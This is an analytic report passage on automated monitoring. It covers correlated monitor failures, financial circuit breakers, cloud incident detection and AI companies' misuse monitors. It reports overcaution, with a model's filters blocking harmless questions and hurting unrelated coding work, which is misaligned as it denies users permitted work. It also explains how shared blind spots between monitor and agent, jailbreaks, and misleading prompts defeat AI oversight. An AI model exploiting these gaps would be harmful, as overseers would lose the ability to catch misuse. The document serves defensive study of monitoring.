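Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a common cause that defeats both, such as a type of file that neither can read. These misses make up 0.1% of all bad actions. The remaining 0.9% are independent, so the probability that both monitors miss a bad action is about

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, or 0.108%

That is eleven times the figure for independent monitors. Out of a million bad actions, about 1,080 get past both monitors instead of 100.

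| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by two monitors | Missed by three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Adding a third monitor of the same kind barely helps once 10% of the misses have a common cause. Reducing that share to 1% helps much more, because two monitors together then miss less than a fifth as much as before.

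The share of misses that two monitors have in common is hard to measure in advance. If each monitor misses 1% of 10,000 bad actions, both would miss about 1 of the same actions if their misses were independent, and about 11 if a tenth of their misses were shared. A test with a few hundred bad actions would probably show no joint misses in either case. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The question has become practical again because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

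AI models share mistakes too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of many language models to the same questions. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. An earlier measure, called error consistency, calculates how much of the remaining room for agreement the models use:

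(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to stop counting different wrong answers as agreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Even a low error consistency score matters for monitors. If two monitors are each wrong 1% of the time and their score is only 0.1, they are wrong at the same time on about 0.11% of cases, almost the same as in the common-cause example.

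Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers were correct, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Part of the difference in scores reflected real accuracy, but the preference remained after the researchers allowed for that. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a small model from its own family to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%, though on a multiple-choice version of the questions the small model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The models in the study are now old and the questions had definite answers, so the size of the effect may differ for current models that monitor agents. A weakness that a monitor shares with the agent may be worse than one that two monitors share, because the agent is then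 most likely to go wrong where the monitor cannot detect it.

Combining different kinds of monitors should reduce the number of mistakes they share. Persuasive text does not affect a lookup table, but a lookup table cannot identify private data in an email. A language model can, but a misleading explanation in the email may lead it to the wrong answer. These two monitors are likely to share fewer mistakes than two language models with similar training. But if both rely on the same log, neither will detect an action that is missing from it.

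## The record of automatic halts in financial markets

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 22.6% in one day. The next year the industry adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all trading after a steep fall to give people time to assess the news, as Connault recounts in *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. Exchanges have since added faster halts for single shares and futures contracts, and trading firms have built automatic pauses into their own programs. Markets therefore provide nearly four decades of evidence on how automatic stops work.

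### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling on news of the European debt crisis, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

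The early buyers were probably high-frequency traders and similar firms, which buy and sell all day and rarely hold much for long. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined E-mini transactions from that day and the three days before. The 16 most active accounts of this kind never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. All such accounts together held at most 6,000, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

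The high-frequency traders soon began passing the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of a total volume of about 55,000, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program set its pace by volume, so those 14 seconds alone allowed it to sell about 5,000 more contracts over the next minute. By then, buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts.

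| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes while prices are rising rapidly |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

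The software that paused trading was a blocking monitor that needed no human decision. It guarded against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stepped in if these orders would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or a little over half a percent, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. It then stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and restarted the market with an auction.

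The pause probably ended the fall. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price rose, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. Buyers returned, and the pause gave them five seconds to place orders while the price stood still. But this is a single event, and nobody can rerun it without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. The causes of the crash are disputed. US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by spoofing, which means placing orders that he meant to cancel, in his case large ones. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, but some researchers doubt that his orders could have caused the crash.

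A second crisis hit individual shares at about 2:45, and trading firms' own monitors helped cause it. Many firms' programs paused automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Pausing was sensible for each firm, whose staff needed to check whether the prices were real and how much money was at risk. Some firms switched to trading by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the earlier volume, and others withdrew completely.

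With so many buyers gone, the only bids left for some sell orders were "stub quotes", placeholders as low as a penny that firms post to meet a formal duty to quote a price. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The CFTC and SEC concluded that it may matter little if one firm withdraws, but that a crisis can develop if many withdraw at once.

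The market-wide circuit breaker did not stop any of this because it required a 10% fall in the Dow at the time, and the Dow fell about 9%. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders responded to price changes much as they had on the previous three days, so a monitor that looked for unusual behaviour by these traders would probably have missed the crash too. In a 2014 version of their paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

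For more than five minutes starting at 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were also delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). The regulators did not consider these delays the main cause of the crash, but a monitor that relied on those quotes would have been checking outdated prices.

### Crashes that last less than a second

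The 2010 crash took minutes, but many price swings end before anyone can notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme swings, in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or roughly a dozen per trading day.

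The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, a statistical pattern that also fits slower price movements. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the power law stopped fitting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that people stop taking part at these speeds and the market enters an "all-machine phase".

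They supported this with a model in which traders choose between strategies based on recent price movements. If the strategies outnumber the traders, few traders act alike and many of their orders cancel out, so the typical price swing grows roughly with the square root of the number of traders. Programs that must decide within milliseconds can use only a short price history, which leaves fewer strategies to choose from. With a history of three up-or-down movements, the model has 16 strategies, so 1,000 traders would average about 60 per strategy. The typical swing then grows in direct proportion to the number of traders. A hundred times as many traders would make swings about 10 times as large in the first case and 100 times as large in the second.

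The match with a grandmaster's reaction time is weak evidence that people have stopped taking part. The price data don't show who traded, and Johnson and colleagues accept that ruling out other explanations may require knowing this. They also need a separate explanation for the 950 milliseconds, which is that most traders own shares and so have less reason to react quickly when prices rise. This is plausible, but they could have found a similar explanation for many other numbers.

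In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a buying frenzy. They attribute most events to brief shortages of standing orders. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event began, and the largest jumps tended to come with small trading volumes. Most events happened soon after the regular session opened or closed, when traders cancel many orders. In such a thin market, one order from a program or a person can move the price by almost 1%. Earlier work by the same research group had traced 60% of events in 2007 and 2008 to single large orders.

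The results from Henrichs and colleagues weaken the argument that speed itself causes the crashes. They do not refute the claim of an all-machine phase, because the researchers used new data and did not repeat the power-law test. The results also suggest that a monitor would do better to measure the gap between buying and selling prices, which widens before the price jumps. How useful such a warning would be depends on how often the gap widens without a jump, which the researchers did not report.

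### How exchanges halt trading

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. For the shares of large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. It is wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95. If shares offered at $95 remain unsold after 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and restarts it with an auction.

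The band blocks an extreme trade immediately, and the 15-second wait avoids a pause when buyers are only momentarily scarce. This system would have prevented the sale of a $40 share for a penny, which happened in 2010. But the ultrafast events that Johnson and colleagues counted can be as small as 0.8%, well inside the bands.

Market-wide circuit breakers compare an index with the previous day's close. The table shows the US thresholds from *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) and the South Korean ones from Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). South Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which pauses only program trading (orders that computers send automatically). Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for Kospi on sharp fall* gives its trigger.

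| Mechanism | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini pause (as of 2010) | Stop orders would move the price more than 6 index points | 5-second pause, then an auction |
| US price band, large companies | Price stuck at the 5% limit for 15 seconds | 5-minute pause, then an auction |
| South Korean sidecar | Index futures down 5% for a minute | 5-minute pause in program trading |
| US market-wide breaker | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% | 15-minute halt |
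| South Korean market-wide breaker | Index down 8% or 15% | 20-minute halt, then a 10-minute auction |

In both countries, a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The US breaker does not halt trading for a 7% or 13% fall after 3:25 p.m., and each of those levels can trigger a halt only once a day.

### The halts of 2015, 2020 and 2026

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy drove the S&P 500 index of US shares down about 5% within minutes of the opening. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders value such a fund by adding up the prices of its holdings. Because some holdings had not started trading or were paused, traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and many stopped buying. Some funds fell by about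 a third, far more than the shares they held. The bands worked as designed, but pausing one security removed information that traders needed to price others. A market-wide halt avoids this problem because it stops trading in all securities at once.

The US market-wide breaker had triggered only once, in October 1997, before the COVID-19 pandemic set it off four times in eight trading days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Time since the opening | S&P 500 at the close |
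|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 4 minutes | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 6 minutes | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 second | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 3 hours 26 minutes | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from six large financial firms, so it was judging a system that its own members run. Its first conclusion is easy to accept, but the second is much harder to establish, because nobody knows how the market would have moved without the halts, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that triggered the halt. On 16 March, most of the 500 shares had not completed their opening auctions when trading was stopped, so the halt mainly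 delayed the start of trading.

These five US halts all followed real bad news, a financial crisis in Asia in 1997 and the pandemic in 2020, rather than a technical malfunction. Trading programs did drive prices down in 2010, but the fall was too small to trigger the breaker. Judged purely as a monitor for faulty algorithms, the breaker has therefore had five false alarms and one miss. Its main purpose is to calm investors, and the record gives little reason to rely on it to catch a runaway program.

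The halt on 7 July 2026 was the sixth that year and the twelfth ever for South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The year's total had reached ten by 15 October, 陈 and 孙 reported for the news agency Xinhua in *韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制* (2026).

On that day the exchange paused program trading for five minutes at 9:08 a.m., according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). A full halt still followed at 12:38 p.m., with the index at 5,528. On 7 July the two measures had also come about three and a half hours apart. The milder pause may still work on other days, because a record of full halts leaves out the days on which it was enough.

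The index closed at 5,554 on 15 October (EconoTimes, *KOSPI Ends Oct. 15 at 5,554.22 After Intraday Trading Halt*, 2026), slightly above its level when the halt began. But it fell 39% from about 8,050 on the day before the July halt to 4,900 on 20 November, when the exchange paused program trading again. Much of the selling reflected doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. A 20-minute halt cannot settle such doubts and can at best stop prices from falling further than they justify.

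### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, because they can't sell during it. If enough of them sell early, they push the price down to the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models how a circuit breaker could make a halt more likely. Two groups of investors disagree about how a share will perform, and the optimists borrow money to buy more of it. They could not sell during a halt, however bad the news became, so they cannot risk being in debt when one starts. As the price nears the threshold, they sell shares to repay their loans. The buyers are the pessimists, who will pay only a low price. Compared with the same market without a circuit breaker, the price level was generally lower, according to MIT Sloan's summary.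 The price was also more volatile, which raised the chance of a halt.

The model shows a real drawback of circuit breakers but leaves out most of their possible benefits. Its investors have the same information, and none uses a faulty program. Models in which some traders know more than others give more support to circuit breakers, as the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out.

The magnet effect is hard to detect in real prices, because an index that has almost reached the threshold will often cross it anyway. If prices move randomly, with no tendency to rise or fall, then

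chance of touching the threshold = 2 × chance of ending the day beyond it

The factor of two arises because an index that touches the threshold is equally likely to end the day above or below it. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5%, and its movement over the rest of the day has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It then has a 40% chance of ending the day down more than 7%, and so an 80% chance of being down 7% at some point, even if nobody rushes to sell.

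China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example of a possible magnet effect. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% soon after the opening, then reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The market had been open for less than 15 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

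The narrow gap between China's thresholds explains part of this. If the index moves randomly after the first halt, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over the rest of the day, a 5% loss has about a 50% chance of reaching 7%. A 7% loss has about a 5% chance of reaching 13%, the second US threshold. China's design therefore made a second halt about ten times as likely, even without a magnet effect.

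It doesn't explain the speed. With the same volatility, the index would typically move about 0.3 percentage points in two minutes, but it fell 2. That fits a rush to sell before the market closed, but the fall could also have come from sell orders that built up during the first halt, or from investors' worries about a weakening currency and the coming end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders.

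The US halts of March 2020 give mixed evidence on whether traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. The MIT Golub Center observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But it also quotes the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which said that on three of the four days the market then stayed near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The NYSE and WFE both have an interest in defending exchanges' circuit breakers. There was also very little trading before the halts to analyse. On 16 March the market had traded for one second, and only on 18 March had it been open for hours. South Korea's ten halts in 2026 should allow a better test. Moise (2023) describes the earlier research on the benefits of circuit breakers, most of it on other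 countries or older data, as conflicting.

### What trading firms have to monitor themselves

Exchanges see only the orders that reach them, so regulators also require trading firms to monitor their own programs. In the European Union, Article 16 of Regulation 2017/589 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and separate risk-control staff to monitor its trading in real time. The firm's systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Other articles require a kill switch that can cancel all the firm's outstanding orders, and checks that block orders with extreme prices or sizes before they reach the exchange. US rules require similar checks from brokers that give customers access to the market.

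The five-second limit covers only the detection delay. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second can send 5,000 before the alert is due. If a trader then needs 30 seconds to understand the alert and use the kill switch, the total rises to 35,000. The limit therefore suits errors that unfold over minutes, such as those at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and the bank Citigroup in 2022. Only a blocking monitor, such as the checks on price and size, is useful against faster errors, and it catches only orders that look wrong individually.

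The requirement to withdraw also applies to each firm separately. A firm that stops a faulty program protects itself and everyone who trades with it. In May 2010, however, many firms withdrew at once because they were all reacting to the same prices, leaving the market without enough buyers.

### AI trading agents

AI agents could make such joint reactions more common if many firms build them on the same few models, and this could worsen price swings in a crisis. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed this risk in her speech *Agents of change*. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

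Even a small correlation between agents' decisions can make it much more likely that many of them sell on the same day. Suppose 100 agents each sell on 5% of days. If they decide independently, the number of sellers per day averages 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a day with 20 sellers is practically impossible. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is just 0.1, the average stays the same but the standard deviation rises to 7.2, and a day with 20 sellers is fairly ordinary. If all the agents decide identically, each day has either no sellers or 100. A regulator who examined any one agent would see it sell on 5% of days in all three cases.

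Nobody yet knows how similar real trading agents will be. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are studying the question through simulations. In one of these, Project Logos, researchers observe agents based on language models in a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding. Such a simulation can show that a shared model or a certain instruction makes the simulated agents sell together, but not how many firms will use such agents or how human traders with real money would respond to them.

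In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks, technology companies and research thought that an outage at a shared AI provider could spread through the financial system within minutes. They thought errors shared by many firms' models might spread more slowly and become visible only when somebody compares the firms. They also noted that having a person check an AI system's decisions, though a popular safeguard, may not always be practical.

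Breeden suggested research into whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. There are several objections to this idea, based on the record of existing halts.

A fall in prices doesn't show whether faulty models or bad news caused it. The March 2020 halts all followed bad news, and a switch meant to catch faulty models would have triggered then too if it reacted to prices alone. To detect a fault in AI models, a monitor would probably have to compare orders across firms and identify which ones came from AI agents. Exchanges would need much more information from their members to do this.

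If the switch stopped only AI agents, it could remove buyers as well as sellers, as the firms' automatic pauses did in 2010. The more AI agents trade, the more buyers it would remove. The closest precedents are South Korea's sidecar and a measure in Thailand. After a market-wide halt on 4 March 2026, Thailand's exchange asked its members to suspend program trading until the close, according to MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026). Firms would also be left holding whatever their agents had bought, and would have to manage it by hand at an especially busy time. Stopping everyone and restarting with an auction, as the E-mini pause did, avoids removing buyers from a market that is still trading, but it also interrupts every trader whose programs are working properly.

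A known threshold could also create a magnet effect. AI agents that expected the switch to cut them off could sell ahead of it within milliseconds, much faster than Chinese investors did in 2016. Regulators could keep the threshold secret, but then firms could not plan for a halt or test whether their systems would handle one.

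## The record of monitoring in cloud services and AI companies

Trading halts are public and have exact times, but the records of most failures in cloud services, which rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet, stay in the operators' private databases. Microsoft has let researchers study its database, which gives the best view of how well automated monitors work from day to day. Much less has been published about monitoring at AI companies, and nearly all of it comes from the companies themselves.

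### What monitors catch at Microsoft

Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, studied a year of incidents in more than 300 Microsoft services. Monitors reported 96.7% of the incidents in 2022, and the rest came from customers, engineers and unknown sources. An alarm counts as an incident even if nobody investigates it, so trivial alarms raise the monitors' share. But even if half of the incidents reported by monitors were trivial, monitors would still have reported about 94% of the remaining incidents.

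Incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors reported, and 3.75 times as long to fix. These ratios probably overstate the time a monitor would have saved, because a fault that is hard for a program to detect may also be hard for people to notice.

Ganatra and colleagues also classified 579 repairs that engineers made after serious incidents, to find out why monitors had missed the early signs.

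| What was wrong | Share of repairs | Share of these incidents that became outages |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor for the situation | 40.4% | 25.8% |
| Missing or unsuitable data | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Wrong alarm rule, such as too high a threshold | 12.8% | 41.3% |
| Monitor covered too little | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| Mainly missing instructions for engineers | 6.4% | 42.5% |
| Bug in the monitor's configuration | 5.9% | 26.7% |

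The remaining 6.4% were unrelated to monitoring. In nearly 60% of the cases, engineers had no monitor for the problem or lacked the data to build one. Almost half of the monitors they then added check for behaviour specific to one service, which no standard list of checks would have included. Better algorithms would not have helped much here, because nobody had thought to check for these problems.

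Microsoft's monitors have done worse on generative AI services, such as those that run OpenAI's models for business customers, than on other services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in a sample from other services. Of the incidents that monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in the other services. Incidents in the AI services also took about 70% longer to fix. Nearly half of these services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other software, so the gap may have narrowed since February 2024, when the data end.

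One monitor in the study uses a sensible rule that can still miss a fault. It raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests have failed over the past 60 minutes. If traffic is steady, the alarm comes after 2.4 minutes when every request starts to fail, and after 48 minutes when 5% do. A fault that affects 3% of requests never triggers it.

A request that returns nonsense doesn't count as a failure. Invalid output, including malfunctions of the filters meant to block harmful content, made up 14.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, and users often reported it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 public incidents involving AI systems as silent. Infrastructure failures, which set off ordinary error alerts, took minutes to hours to detect on average. In another category, all five incidents were silent and took months to detect.

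### Gray failure

A fault that affects 3% of requests may be a complete breakdown for the customers who send those requests. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray failure as one in which a system appears unhealthy to at least one user, which can be another program, but healthy to its own monitor.

One example comes from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on physical machines in a data centre.

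1. A software bug breaks the virtual machine's connection to the outside network.
2. The customer's programs keep running but can't reach anyone.
3. A monitor elsewhere in the data centre waits for heartbeats, regular signals that the virtual machine is running. An agent on the same physical machine collects them through an internal channel and forwards them.
4. The heartbeats never use the broken connection, so they arrive on time and the monitor records the virtual machine as healthy.
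5. Nobody repairs anything until the customer complains.

In one recorded case, the monitor marked the machine as down only when the customer rebooted it.

Automatic recovery can make a gray failure worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a bug hid this from the program that distributed the data. The program kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and crashed again. Eventually a monitor took the server out of service. This put more load on the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way until the failure spread through the system.

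Extra hardware doesn't always help either. Data-centre networks have several core switches, and traffic goes round a switch that stops working. It doesn't go round one that silently loses some of the data. If one request leads to m exchanges with other servers, and each exchange uses one of n switches at random, the chance that the request passes through a particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

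With 16 switches and 100 exchanges, this is 99.8%, so a single faulty switch can delay nearly every request. With 32 switches it is still 96%, and twice as many switches could go wrong.

Huang and colleagues recommend measuring what users experience, for example by sending test messages between servers or counting the network traffic inside each virtual machine. They also suggest combining reports from many parts of the system, since each part has only a partial view. Too many test messages, however, can add to the load on an already strained system. They base their claim that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents on their experience at Microsoft, not on a count of incidents. The claim does fit the later figures for AI services, where a model can answer every request promptly and still give bad answers.

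### When the overload outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes metastable failures, in which a temporary trigger, such as a surge in traffic, overloads a system and the overload sustains itself after the trigger has gone. An alarm for such a failure loses most of its value within minutes.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, and most get no answer in time. Without answers to store, the cache stays empty, so the overload continues even after the cache is working again.

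More often, the overload lasts because programs that get no answer try again. Suppose a service can handle 300 requests a second and normally gets 250, and each failed request leads to as many as two retries. The load can then triple to 750. If a fault temporarily cuts the capacity to 100, the service recovers as long as engineers repair the fault before retries push the load to 300. Once the load has passed 300, the service stays overloaded even after the repair. To be sure of recovery, the operators then have to turn away more than 60% of the original requests, leaving fewer than 100 a second, so that the load stays below 300 even if it triples.

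If retries add 5% of the normal load each minute, engineers have four minutes to detect and repair the fault. With a normal load of 150 instead of 250, they would have 20 minutes, because the load could double before it reached 300. Spare capacity gives a monitor more time, but operators have a strong reason to run their systems close to the limit, since unused capacity costs money.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, some of them only probable, and added one from inside Twitter. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. Retries sustained the overload in more than half of the cases.

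They believe that most or all of the affected systems had automatic alarms, so the outages probably lasted long more because recovery was hard than because detection was slow. Operators usually had to cut the load, but they could not tell by how much without understanding the feedback. During a test at Twitter, engineers cut the load three times, and one core service still fell short of its target until it restarted.

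Monitors can help by measuring the overload directly and raising the alarm before it reaches the point where fixing the trigger is no longer enough to end it. That point depends on the service, and *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulations that help engineers find it in advance.

### Too many alarms

Engineers can get earlier alarms by lowering thresholds, but they also get more false alarms. When the ride-hailing company Uber used fixed thresholds, tight ones could produce hundreds of false alarms a day, according to an article by Uber (2015) about Argos, the system that replaced them. Demand for rides rises every Saturday night, and a thunderstorm in Chicago once increased it by 300%, so no fixed threshold suited every hour.

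Uber's Argos recalculates its thresholds every hour and compares each new measurement with them. A slower program then examines only the unusual measurements and combines several data streams to judge whether the cause is an outage or high demand. Uber reported that nine out of ten alerts that reached an engineer's pager were real. It gave no figure for missed outages, although it called avoiding them the most important requirement.

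At Microsoft, Ganatra and colleagues called a monitor "non-actionable" if engineers investigated fewer than 10% of its alarms. Most services had few such monitors, but in a few services they made up more than half of all monitors. Alarm overload therefore seems to be concentrated in certain teams, and a company-wide average would hide it.

Security teams report much larger numbers, averaging over 2,000 alerts a day according to Illumio's *Global Cloud Detection and Response Report*. At five minutes each, checking 2,000 alerts would take 167 hours, or the full shifts of 21 analysts. Illumio sells security software and so benefits from a high figure, but even half as many alerts would fill the shifts of more than ten analysts. Teams therefore filter out most alerts automatically, so nobody sees an attack that the filter mistakes for noise.

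Engineers can also miss or misread an alarm. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) describes an incident in which unrelated error messages from other systems obscured the important one and delayed detection. In another, engineers took the signal for a problem that would resolve itself.

### What AI companies monitor

AI companies have the same volume problem, and their monitors have to assess the meaning of text as well as error rates. The table compares three monitors in normal use.

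| Monitor | What it checks | When it acts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real-time classifiers | Requests and answers, for help with weapons such as chemical or biological ones | During the conversation, which it can block | All traffic on the models it protects |
| Anthropic's self-assessment | Conversations, for many kinds of misuse | Just after each answer, without blocking | A large portion of traffic |
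| OpenAI's internal monitor | Its own coding agents' actions and written reasoning | After the fact, with serious cases going to people within 30 minutes | 99.9% of internal coding traffic |

Anthropic built the real-time classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also used 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse 0.38% more harmless requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), increases of this size limited how widely the system could be used.

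The new version adds only about 1% to the computation, compared with 23.7% for the first. When a language model processes text, it produces internal values called activations, and a simple program called a probe reads them for signs of harmful content. Because the model has already calculated these values, the probe needs almost no extra computation. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a United Nations University article, and only those go on to a classifier that needs more computation. If this second check used as much computation as the whole first version, running it on 5.5% of exchanges would add 0.055 × 23.7%, or 1.3%, close to the published figure.

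The new classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of normal use. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break them and found one serious weakness. These are Anthropic's own results, but the test was large and adversarial.

Users of newer models have reported more false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters switched users to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?", though the problem disappeared within days. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites later figures from Anthropic, in which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on the coding test Terminal-Bench. Both are the same underlying model, and Fable scored lower because cybersecurity filters interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. For these models, the useful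 work lost to false alarms may matter more than the cost of running the monitor.

Self-assessment takes little extra compute for a similar reason, since Claude has already processed the conversation it is assessing. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each answer, prompting Claude to give the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The system has run since June 2026, and Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that it only flags conversations, while other safeguards handle blocking.

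Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI monitor, so misuse that both miss doesn't lower them. If misuse is rare, most flags will be false even at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the priority ranking will largely determine which conversations people read. Because the model assesses its own conversation, a prompt that misleads it about a request may also mislead it about the safety of its answer.

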